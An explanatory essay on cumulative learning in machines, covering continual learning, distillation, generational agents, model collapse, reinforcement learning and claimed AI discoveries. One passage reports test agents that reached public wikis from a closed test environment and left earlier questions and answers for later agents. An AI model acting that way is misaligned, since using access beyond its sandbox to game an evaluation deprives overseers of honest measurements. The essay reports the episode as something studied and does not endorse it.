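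Many products therefore save the lesson outside the network. The model writes a note, such as "refund complaints are urgent", and a program stores it in a file. In a later session, the program adds the note to the input, and the model uses it through in-context learning. Coding assistants do this with files that describe a project and its conventions. The method works well for facts and rules, but less well for skills that nobody can fully put into words. Even for facts and rules, the model has to write down the right thing and the program has to find the note when it is needed.

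### Coaching a new employee

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in June 2025 that language models haven't replaced more office workers mainly because they don't improve on the job. He had spent about 100 hours building tools with them for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models did a passable job from the start, but he couldn't get them to improve as a new member of staff would. He thinks people are valuable at work mostly because they accumulate context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise.

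Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by having a student play until she makes a mistake, then sending her away and writing down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play the piece without ever having practised. However good the notes are, none of these students will learn to play. Patel acknowledged that models improve within a session. After he had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, a model's suggestions for the rest became useful, but the model lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended.

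Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied on Patel's podcast in February 2026 that models may not need to learn on the job the way humans do, because broad training and a long input could cover most of what a job requires. A model that accepts a million tokens can take in about 750,000 words at once, which a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to finish.

This is a good answer when the relevant knowledge is written down, as it is for a software project. It is less convincing for the saxophone, because reading about playing doesn't replace practice. Models also use some parts of a long input better than others. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models often missed information in the middle of an input that they could use when it was at the beginning or end, although later models have improved.

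Another reply is that developers can train a model for a job in advance, so that it has less to learn on the job. Patel answered in December 2025 that jobs involve too many small judgements specific to one workplace for anyone to build training for each. He expected gradual progress, rather than one breakthrough, in continual learning, which means learning new things after training and retaining them without losing old knowledge. That seems plausible, since in-context learning also improved over several years.

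Some recent methods reduce forgetting considerably. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reported that ordinary further training on new facts lowered a model's score on older general-knowledge questions by 89%. When they changed only the small part of a special memory layer most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned them equally well.

In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a way to move what a model learns in context into its weights:

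1. The model gets a task without help and writes an answer.
2. A copy of the model sees the same task together with an expert's demonstration, and calculates how probable each word of the answer should have been.
3. Training moves the first model towards those probabilities.

The copy acts as a teacher that has just seen how to do the task. Since the student trains on its own attempts, the method resembles DAgger, where the expert comments on situations the robot reached by itself. The changes to the weights tend to be small because teacher and student start out as the same model. In the experiments, a single model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones, and it learned each better than with ordinary training on the demonstrations. But the method can preserve only what the model can pick up from a demonstration.

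Robots can keep corrections in a similar way. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a robot policy on the robot's own attempts and on operators' corrections. By the company's own measurements, the robot then completed some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso, more than twice as fast as before. Both this robot and Shenfeld's model needed a prepared collection of attempts or demonstrations and a separate round of training, whereas a new barista can often remember a single remark from the person beside her.

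## Can machines learn from each other in groups?

If human ability depends on many people adding to a common store of knowledge, even a machine that learned perfectly from one teacher would lack something important. In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a single intelligence can't keep making itself smarter, because most of what makes a person capable lies outside the brain, in language, tools and institutions. His evidence, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), is that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed a greater intelligence. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued similarly in the New Yorker in 2021 that people today are no more intelligent than their ancestors, but have thousands of tools for thinking, such as double-entry bookkeeping, and use them to invent better ones. In a passage quoted on the website of Choe Lab (2021), Chiang concludes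 that civilisation as a whole improves itself in this way, rather than any one person.

*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, mentions programs that had recently improved very fast at Go. Go is an unusually easy case, because every game has a clear winner and a program can practise alone. Chollet and Chiang may well be right that in most other fields civilisations, rather than lone minds, improve knowledge. But that is no reason to think a civilisation of machines would fail. Chiang objected to that idea on the grounds that we were a long way from building one AI equal to a human, let alone billions.

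Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that language models have no culture, by which he meant a growing body of knowledge that they write for each other. He asked why no model writes a book for other models. He saw such a culture as something developers hadn't built yet, and did not say that they couldn't.

### Sharing weights

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that machines can share knowledge far better than people can. Identical copies of a network can each study different material and then pool what they have learned. Developers do this whenever they train a large model on many chips at once:

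1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
2. Each copy processes different examples and calculates how its weights should change.
3. The copies exchange these changes and average them.
4. Every copy applies the average, so they all have the same weights again.

Each copy ends the round with the weights it would have had if it had processed every copy's examples itself. If a thousand people could do this, each could read a different book and all of them would know what was in all thousand books.

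To get a sense of the scale, we can compare this with speech. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that people convey about 39 bits of information a second, whichever of 17 languages they speak. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Saying them aloud would take

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 39 = 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 13,000 years without a break. A 100-gigabit connection could send them in under three minutes.

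However, weights take up more bits than the knowledge they store. Developers can often round weights to four bits with little loss, so much of the detail in a 16-bit weight is unnecessary. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a trillion weights would hold as much information as about 1,600 years of talking. People also need fewer bits than this comparison suggests, because they can rely on what the listener already knows. For example, someone who says "Turn left at the church" doesn't have to explain what a church is.

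Sharing weights also works only between matching networks. Suppose two networks have learned to recognise cats and dogs. In the first, one unit detects cats' ears and another detects dogs' noses. In the second, the same two units are swapped. Both networks work well, but averaging their weights would make each unit respond weakly to both ears and noses, so neither would detect its feature properly. In 2017, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google averaged pairs of networks trained on different data to read handwritten digits. The average was worse than either network if the two had started from different random weights, but better than either if they had started from the same ones.

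Robots with the same design can swap weights too. *Social learning in swarm robotics* (Bredeche and Fontbonne, 2021) describes a simulation of 100 small robots collecting objects, each controlled by a network with 98 weights. When two robots came close, each sent the other some of its weights and the number of objects it had recently collected. A robot adopted the weights it received if the sender had collected more. At first the robots moved at random and collected almost nothing, but in all 32 runs they improved until their performance levelled off.

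By the end of a run, all 100 robots had the same set of weights. Bredeche and Fontbonne had switched off the random changes that their method normally makes when a robot copies a weight, so the swarm could only combine values that at least one robot had from the start. Once all the robots had the same weights, the swarm could not improve further.

Language models in use don't share weights in this way, because developers usually keep a released model's weights fixed. If a shop manager teaches one copy her rule for sorting complaints, the other copies don't learn it unless the developers collect her conversation and train on it. Hinton describes a great advantage that machines have during training, but most of them lose it once they are in use.

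### Learning from a different network

Networks that don't match can learn from each other through distillation, which means training one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the method in 2015. They pointed out that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers are also informative. A network that recognises a picture of a BMW may give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The student learns from this that cars look more like garbage trucks than like carrots, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

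In one experiment, researchers trained a student model to read handwritten digits but removed every 3 from its training data. The student could still learn something about 3s from the probability that the teacher model gave to "3" when classifying other digits. At first the student answered "3" too rarely, but after the researchers adjusted a single number to correct this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

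A student model can also learn from a teacher's text alone. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions written by its model R1. According to DeepSeek, one student, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, then solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, it solved 47%. Learning from another model's work was therefore more effective than practicing alone, though R1 was a much larger model and DeepSeek had already paid to train it.

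A student model can pick up things that nobody meant to teach it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on the lists, a student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. This generally happened only when the student and teacher had started from the same model, probably because the effect depends on matching weights.

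Distillation brings student models closer to their teacher's level, but knowledge accumulates only if some students surpass the teacher and later students learn from them.

### Generations of learners

Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested this in 2024 with reinforcement learning in small simulated worlds. In one task, an agent had to discover the right order to visit several goals. Each new generation could watch an agent from the previous one, but also had to practise without its help. In one version, each generation trained a new network from scratch. In the other, the weights stayed fixed during the test, and an agent could pass on only what it had worked out in its lifetime.

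In both versions, later generations did better than earlier ones. They also did better than a single agent that learned for as long as all the generations combined. This second result meets the test set out at the start for the group form of the claim.

The experiment worked when the agents balanced watching with practising. Agents need practice to improve on what they copy, and without copying they have to start from the beginning. Cook's result agrees with Boyd and Richerson's point that copying helps a population when people improve what they have copied. Starting again may also help a network, because long training can make it harder to change what the network learned early on.

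These were simple tasks with a score that showed an agent whether it had improved. The researchers also decided when one generation ended and the next began.

### A world of language models

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a less controlled experiment. Its agents lived on a 50-by-50 grid and had to find food to survive. They could move, send messages, give or steal energy, and have offspring with slightly different personalities. No agent lived longer than 100 time steps. The agents were copies of the Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, and their weights never changed.

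The agents could leave written notes on the board, which others could read, edit, carry or destroy. A note could outlast its author, so the population could build up something like Karpathy's culture. Each run began with 20 agents and ended after 3,000 steps or when they had all died. The researchers ran each condition five times. The table shows the averages for six of the eight conditions.

| Condition | Steps the population lasted | Notes per agent |
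|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, a little encouragement, memory of one step | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Instructions that encourage creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Instructions that give only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Memory of 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| Memory of 20 steps and plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 |
| Agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Agents told to be creative wrote a great deal, but neglected to eat or reproduce and soon died out. Agents with plentiful food died out sooner than agents with the same memory but scarce food, and they fought more over territory.

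To find out whether the notes built on each other, the researchers had another language model trace which earlier notes each new one drew on. In the standard condition, the longest chain averaged 175 notes. One chain started with agents introducing themselves and ended with a detailed plan for sharing energy. In another case, an agent left markers along a path, and others later used them to find their way and gather food. When agents couldn't read the notes, the chains stayed short and groups divided their work less.

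The researchers conclude that culture accumulated when the population survived long enough, the agents could read each other's notes, they didn't have too much to remember, and they balanced creativity with finding food. But the evidence that the agents' knowledge improved is weak. The longest chain averaged 102 notes with plentiful food and 175 in the standard condition, but the standard populations lasted four times as long, so they had more time to build chains. The researchers measured complexity using features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, which don't show whether a note is useful. One note that scored 4 out of 5 for novelty announced an "Energy Sharing Hub" that would transfer 10 energy when activated, but the hub could not have done anything because notes in this world are only text.

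The populations that couldn't read notes also survived the longest. The researchers suggest that these agents had less to process. That may be right, but it means any benefit from reading notes didn't outweigh the extra processing. The experiment also wasn't designed to show that the group produced something its members couldn't produce alone. A language model trained on thousands of constitutions and project plans can write one in a single attempt. The experiment does show that agents will edit and extend each other's work without being told to, which is part of what Karpathy found missing.

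### Agents on a wiki

A few months later, agents outside a laboratory began leaving notes for each other, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on questions that required looking up numbers on public statistics websites. Each agent got five or six versions of a question, with a wait between them, and afterwards lost everything it had learned. Some agents discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their closed test environment. An agent on its fourth question would write the earlier ones and its answers on a wiki, so that an agent still on its second could prepare.

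*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the public record of the edits. It focuses on 1,201 usernames, each representing roughly one agent, and examines how the agents chose a page, a username and the wording of their notes.

In all three cases, an agent chose an option about as often as the option appeared in what it could see. If 20% of the last 30 usernames contained "Scout", the next agent had about a 20% chance of putting "Scout" in its own. For wording, the researchers used the formula

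chance of writing form A = a + (1 − a − b) × (share of A in view),

where a is the chance of writing A when only the alternative, B, is in view, and b is the reverse. For example, some agents called the fourth question "R4" and others "#4". An agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. If we assume a 4% chance of the opposite, an agent that sees 60% "R4" will write it

0.05 + 0.91 × 0.6 = 60%

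of the time. A conformist would choose the majority form more often than that. These agents were copying in proportion, so chance and the order of arrival had a large influence on which form won.

A simple model of the usernames also fits the data. In the model, each new agent builds a name from three pieces, copying each piece from a recent name 93% of the time and inventing it 7% of the time. The model produces 252 different pieces, and the real agents used 256. This close match counts for less because the researchers chose the 7% partly to produce it. The model also reproduces how many pieces were common and how many were rare, which is better evidence. Similar models describe how first names come into fashion among people.

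De Marzo and colleagues warn that such a group is easy to steer. When the wording on a page conflicted with recent edits, agents followed the page 72% of the time. Anyone who writes on a page first can therefore influence every agent that reads it, without access to the agents. Unlike most human groups, this one had no member who remembered how things were done before.

None of the three copying models accounts for quality. If the agents copied everything this way, they would not accumulate knowledge, because in Henrich's model accumulation depends on learners finding and copying the best person. But the study covered mostly choices where no option was better, such as "R4" versus "#4". It did not test whether agents preferred correct answers to wrong ones, or whether the notes helped them pass. The agents also did little to improve the wiki as a shared tool. They never added an index, and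 by the end 88% of the pages had no links from other pages.

### The problem of sameness

Groups of language models easily reach agreement. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on one name. According to De Marzo and colleagues, other experiments have found that conformity can lead a group to positions its members would reject individually.

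Models also give similar answers before they communicate. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Developers can make a model choose less probable words more often, but *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the model's answers are still more similar than people's.

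A group whose members make the same mistakes gains little from its size. Suppose each member answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 75% of the time with 11 members and 98% with 101. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time however many vote. Real models are somewhere in between. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong in one large set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

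In Henrich's model of population size, improvement depends on a few learners surpassing the person they imitate, so it also slows when learners are alike. If a million copies of a machine always give the same answer, the variation in learners' results (β) is zero, and the million do no better than one.

Zhong and colleagues used this model to study people who rely on AI. They assumed that letting AI do most of a task halves both the usual loss in copying, α, and the variation, β, while doing the work oneself and asking AI only for advice cuts the loss by 20% and the variation by 5%. With α = 5, β = 1 and 500 people, Henrich's formula gives a rise in average skill per generation of 1.8 without AI, 2.5 with advice and 0.9 if AI does most of the work. But people who let AI do most of the work get better results than their neighbours because they lose less in copying, so in the simulation this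 approach spread even though it slowed progress for everyone. These percentages are assumptions, so the model shows only what would happen if AI affected people in this way.

When models train on text written by other models, rare cases can disappear. Suppose one text in 1,000 describes an unusual side effect of a drug. If the next model trains on 1,000 texts sampled from its predecessor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the side effect. If none does, later models can't recover it from each other. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called model collapse, in 2024 by training each generation of a small language model on the previous generation's output. Given the start of a passage about medieval building, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

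In that experiment, model-written text replaced most or all of the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that in practice new text is added to the old. In the simplest case they analysed, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large as after one. If the data accumulates, the error after n generations is

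1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original, which is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. Later that year, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued that this is too optimistic. In their analysis, even a small share of model-written text can stop a model from improving as its training data grows.

Another remedy is to check the text before training on it. DeepSeek, for example, kept only R1's correct solutions to problems whose answers it could verify. This works well for mathematics, but not for claims about a drug's rare side effects, which nobody can confirm without studying patients.

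### Henrich's hopes and worries

In Patel's podcast interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich says he thinks AI has great potential to enlarge the collective brain. He has no strong opinions about a future population of billions of AIs, but he worries about what it might lack.

Copying mistakes can help both people and robots find better ways of doing things. Henrich says a huge number of innovations came from people who copied something wrongly and ended up with something better. Robohub's *Noisy imitation speeds up group learning* (2013) describes two small robots that each had to learn a route across a compartment. A robot took about 360 minutes to learn the route alone and 60 if it could sometimes watch a robot that already knew it. Two beginners that watched each other also learned faster than they did alone, partly because one occasionally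 miscopied the other and found a better move.

Patel suggests that the false statements language models make up may serve a similar purpose. Random mistakes are easy to add to a machine, but the robots benefited from theirs because they learned through practice which moves worked. A group of language models that only read each other's notes would have no such test, so its mistakes would be as likely to spread as its improvements.

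Henrich also mentions chance meetings, pointing to a study of Silicon Valley in which companies were more likely to cite each other's patents if their employees went to the same coffee shops. Patel answers that AIs could in effect meet everyone at once. That could make things worse if one solution spreads everywhere too early, as petrol cars did. *TerraLingua* cites an experiment in which groups of language models innovated most when only some of them could communicate. Developers can limit who communicates with whom, so this worry seems easier to deal with than most.

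A third worry is that machines would face too few shocks. Wars, pandemics and bad harvests force people to change what they do, and Henrich thinks they bring new information into a society. He is also wary of copying that is too exact. Patel imagines making a thousand copies of a team of AIs that works as well as an excellent company. Henrich replies that the same team might not work a decade later, when everything around it has changed, though keeping many different versions could solve this.

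For now, Henrich is more interested in AI that helps groups of people solve problems, because people have things they care about and want to invent.

### Robots built to work alone

Machines with bodies could test what they learn from each other against the physical world. But Amanda Prorok, a professor of collective intelligence and robotics at Cambridge, argues that engineers still design them as solitary learners. In her Science Robotics editorial, summarised by Gardner (2025), she points out that standard AI textbooks present the basic problem as one machine in a world without others. She would prefer groups of specialised robots that learn from the beginning to work together and to know when they need help. She also argues that such groups would need less training than a single model that can do everything, which requires disproportionately more training for each improvement.

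Prorok's description doesn't quite fit how robots share data. Astribot trained Lumo-2 on recordings from several makes of robot, so Lumo-2 could benefit from what other robots had done without working alongside them. But pooling recordings can't teach a robot to hand over a tray at the right moment or to notice that its partner is stuck. A good test of her proposal would compare robots that trained as a team against the same number of robots running one large model, at the same total cost.

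## Can machines go beyond the people they learn from?

If every member of a group only copies the others, the group ends up knowing only what its best-informed members knew at the start, because sharing knowledge doesn't create new knowledge. Alison Gopnik's comparison of large AI models to the printing press implies that they have the same limit, since the press spread new ideas very effectively but didn't create any.

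### AI as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that we should compare large AI models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies rather than with minds. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, which a shopper can use without knowing how factories work. A language model condenses what people have written, so someone who asks it for help with a job application is in effect getting help from thousands of earlier applicants. In a talk described by the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik made a similar point with the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers claim to make soup from stones while the villagers supply the carrots, onions and chicken.

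Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, distinguish passing knowledge on from finding things out. They write that a child who experiments compares her beliefs with the world and changes them when they turn out to be wrong. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true. If most texts on a subject repeat the same mistake, the model scores best by predicting the mistake.

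Yiu and colleagues accept that imitators can generalise. For example, someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf can work out that a longer one will reach a higher shelf. Yiu and colleagues reserve "innovation" for conclusions that go well beyond what the learner has been given.

None of this shows that machines can never go beyond the people they learn from. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't find things out, since human brains do. But they think large models can't do this, and that adding data and computing power won't change that.

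### Children against models

Yiu and colleagues tested whether models can find new uses for familiar objects. Suppose you need to draw a circle without a compass, and you can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the ruler doesn't help here. The teapot does, because you can trace its round base. The researchers gave problems like this to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. For comparison, they also asked which object goes best with the usual tool. For a compass, the expected answer is the ruler.

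| Who answered | Chose the object that goes with the tool | Chose the object that does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Guessing would score 33%. The last model did far worse than that on the second question, presumably because it kept choosing the ruler.

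All five models did better at associating objects than at finding a new use for one, as Gopnik's view predicts. But GPT-4 was only nine points behind the children, and judging by the published standard errors, that gap could be due to chance, while its gap with the adults is too large for that. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only a few months before GPT-4, so the scores were rising fast. Yiu and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4 did better because it had trained on pictures or because of human feedback.

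Their other test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Some versions need only one blicket, and others need two blocks together. Four-year-olds who were free to play with the machine worked out how to turn it on. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several models, including ChatGPT, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models failed to work out the rule, though some cited the researchers' own articles about blickets, which shows how hard it is to keep models from learning about a published test.

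The children had chosen their own experiments, though, while the models had to interpret someone else's. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Richards, Gopnik and Precup, 2026) compared adults with models and let both choose what to test. Some of the best models came close to the adults at working out the rule, but they often explored less efficiently. The task was harder for both adults and models when the machine needed two blocks together.

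The choice of test matters a lot in that case. Suppose two of four blocks have to be on the machine at once to light it. Trying single blocks will never light the machine, and trying one pair after another can take five tests. Leaving out one block at a time takes at most three, because if the machine stays dark, the missing block is one of the two.

So the 2023 finding that models can't work out such rules no longer holds for the best models, at least when they are compared with adults. In the talk, Gopnik called four-year-olds "incredibly good" at thinking of something new, adults "not so good" and large models "terrible". The 2026 result doesn't fit well with "terrible", but it compares models only with adults, so it can't show whether they have caught up with four-year-olds.

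### How pooling can beat every teacher

A learner can surpass all her teachers without discovering anything. Suppose a traveller asks three people which of two roads leads to the station. Each is right 70% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. If she follows the majority, she will be right whenever at least two of them are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78%.

As with groups of language models, the gain disappears if all three make the same mistakes.

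In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues found that a chess network could outplay the people it learned from. They trained it to predict the moves of online players with ratings up to 1,000, and it played at a rating of about 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 95%.

The network could do this because weak players blunder in different ways. In a given position, 40% of them might find the good move while the others choose among a dozen bad ones. A network that picks each move as often as the players did will blunder as often as they did. If it always picks the most common move, it is in effect taking a vote, and the good move wins. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them. The researchers suspect that the stronger players' games were not varied enough.

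This network surpassed the best human examples in its training by imitation alone, although the innovation form of the claim implies that a machine's best work stays within reach of those examples. Gopnik could still fairly call such a network a better library. Pooling has a different limit, because a vote can't select a move that no voter would play.

### Learning from results

To find such a move, a program has to try things out. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, started with the rules of Go and random play. It improved by repeating a cycle:

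1. A network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. The program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, which usually leads to a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the exploration favoured and the player who actually won.

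AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with each round of exploration starting from better guesses than the last. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues trained a similar network on human games, which was better at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard sequences of moves that people had developed over centuries, and eventually preferred some variations that were new to human players.

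Go suits this method because the rules settle who has won. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers train language models in a similar way. A model writes, say, 16 solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely. In a method that DeepSeek uses, the weight of each solution in training is

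(its score − the average score) ÷ (the standard deviation of the scores).

If four of the 16 solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 12 were right, each of those would get only 0.58, so a right solution counts for more when it is rare. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this kind of training raised a model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The model had no human solutions to copy at this stage.

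If all 16 solutions are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, using what it learned from human text. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that such training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Trained models did better than the originals with one attempt per problem, but the originals solved more problems with hundreds of attempts. Even a model that gets a problem right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts. However, researchers at NVIDIA reported soon afterwards that much longer training let a small model solve some puzzles that the original had failed at every attempt.

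Even rare successes can lead to something new if each becomes the starting point for the next attempt. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works this way. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs go back into the model's input for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. The saving is small, but nobody had found it in 56 years, and anyone can check it by doing the algebra.

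The economist Tyler Cowen brought up the progress of such "reasoning" models in an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*. Gopnik answered that the models reproduce patterns of reasoning that people have left on the web, much as a pupil applies a rule for multiplication. When Cowen pointed out that a model can beat most economists on a problem he has just invented, she asked whether it would have a new insight or only apply existing methods. She said that a legal code contains more law than any lawyer knows, but we don't think of it as a lawyer. She would be impressed by a model that designed experiments and learned something that the people around it didn't know.

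Her answer describes pretraining well, but it leaves out the training that comes afterwards. She also said that models make things up because they are trained to produce what people will like. This is a reasonable criticism of training on human ratings, but when a program checks the answer, a wrong solution fails however convincing it looks.

### Does learning begin with imitation?

In an April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that learning from human data is approaching its limit in mathematics, coding and science. New theorems and technologies aren't in the data, because nobody has found them yet. Silver and Sutton expect future machines to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years.

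They also want rewards to depend on those consequences, not on what a person thinks of a plan. Someone who rates cake recipes by reading them will mark down a good recipe that looks odd. If people bake the cake and report how it tastes, the odd recipe can get a good rating.

Sutton went further on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that September, where he said imitation isn't basic to learning, even in humans. He argued that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and that squirrels learn without going to school. Patel replied with Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which has too many steps for one person to work out alone. Sutton agreed that culture matters, but he sees it as a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals.

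Researchers who study cultural evolution would answer that this addition accounts for most of what people can do. They could also point out that people sometimes draw the wrong lesson from experience. For example, cooks who learn to prepare bitter cassava by trial and error would tend to choose the shorter recipe, which slowly poisons them.

Both sides could be right, because Sutton describes how learning works and Henrich describes where people's knowledge comes from. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children have to learn to imitate. When a father copies his baby's smile, for example, the baby can connect the sight of a smile with the feeling of making one. If Heyes is right, imitation develops out of ordinary experience and then becomes the source of most human knowledge. DeepMind's simulated agent developed imitation in roughly this way, learning to follow a knowledgeable partner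 because doing so earned points.

Machines can learn without human examples when trials are quick and harmless and the results are certain, as in Go. In medicine, a single trial can take years and harm patients, so starting from scratch would be unreasonable. Silver and Sutton themselves cite a case that combines human examples with practice, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof. It started with about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by practicing with a program that checked its work.

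### What machines have found

The research institute Epoch AI has a collection of 68 unsolved math problems called the FrontierMath Erdős set. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved only two of them, but we would expect none if machines could never go beyond what people already know.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger collection in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. By the following day, other mathematicians had had little time to examine them.

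Lean confirms that the formal statement is true, but people still have to check that it means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. Lean also doesn't check whether the theorem is new or interesting. And nobody can calculate a success rate from the number 722 without knowing how many problems the model attempted.

It can be hard to tell whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, which was useful but didn't go beyond what people had already done.

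A dispute about biology in September 2026 is harder to resolve. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

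If those findings reached the Claude model that worked on the enzymes, it may have learned part of the answer from people. Otherwise, Claude and those people may have found the same thing independently, as scientists often do. The enzymes are the same either way, so finding out which happened would require records of Claude's training data, its input during the project and what the scientists working with it suggested.

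Historians have had the same difficulty with people. Gottfried Leibniz read some of Isaac Newton's unpublished mathematics on a visit to London in 1676, and their supporters argued for decades about whether Leibniz had invented calculus independently. Nobody took this to show that Leibniz was incapable of a new idea. Human discoveries nearly always build on what other people have found, so a machine's discovery shouldn't have to be free of human influence to count. But the enzyme case isn't strong evidence of what Claude can do alone until we know what it had been told.

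### Do people keep what machines find?

When a machine finds a better way to do something, people can learn from the machine. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether they would go on using what they had learned after the machine was gone. They designed a game in which players make ten moves across a map of linked points. Each link adds or subtracts a certain number of points. Links worth 200 are easy to reach, so a player who avoids losses can score up to 2,000. A player who accepts three losses of 50 gets access to links worth 400 and can score up to

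3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

The researchers placed 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three players in the first generation were machines that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The machines could see no further ahead on the map than people, but in five minutes they practised on 1,000 maps, while people managed six. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine.

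None of the 195 people in the first generation found the better strategy. In the populations without machines, only one person out of 600 found it, and four others then learned it. In the populations with machines, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from one. People in nine of these 15 populations were still using the strategy in the last generation, three generations after anyone had watched a machine, while people in the other six had stopped using it by then.

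Every map was new to the players, so they had not just memorised moves. In the populations that started with machines, about 30% to 50% of people in each later generation also wrote down that accepting losses is worthwhile.

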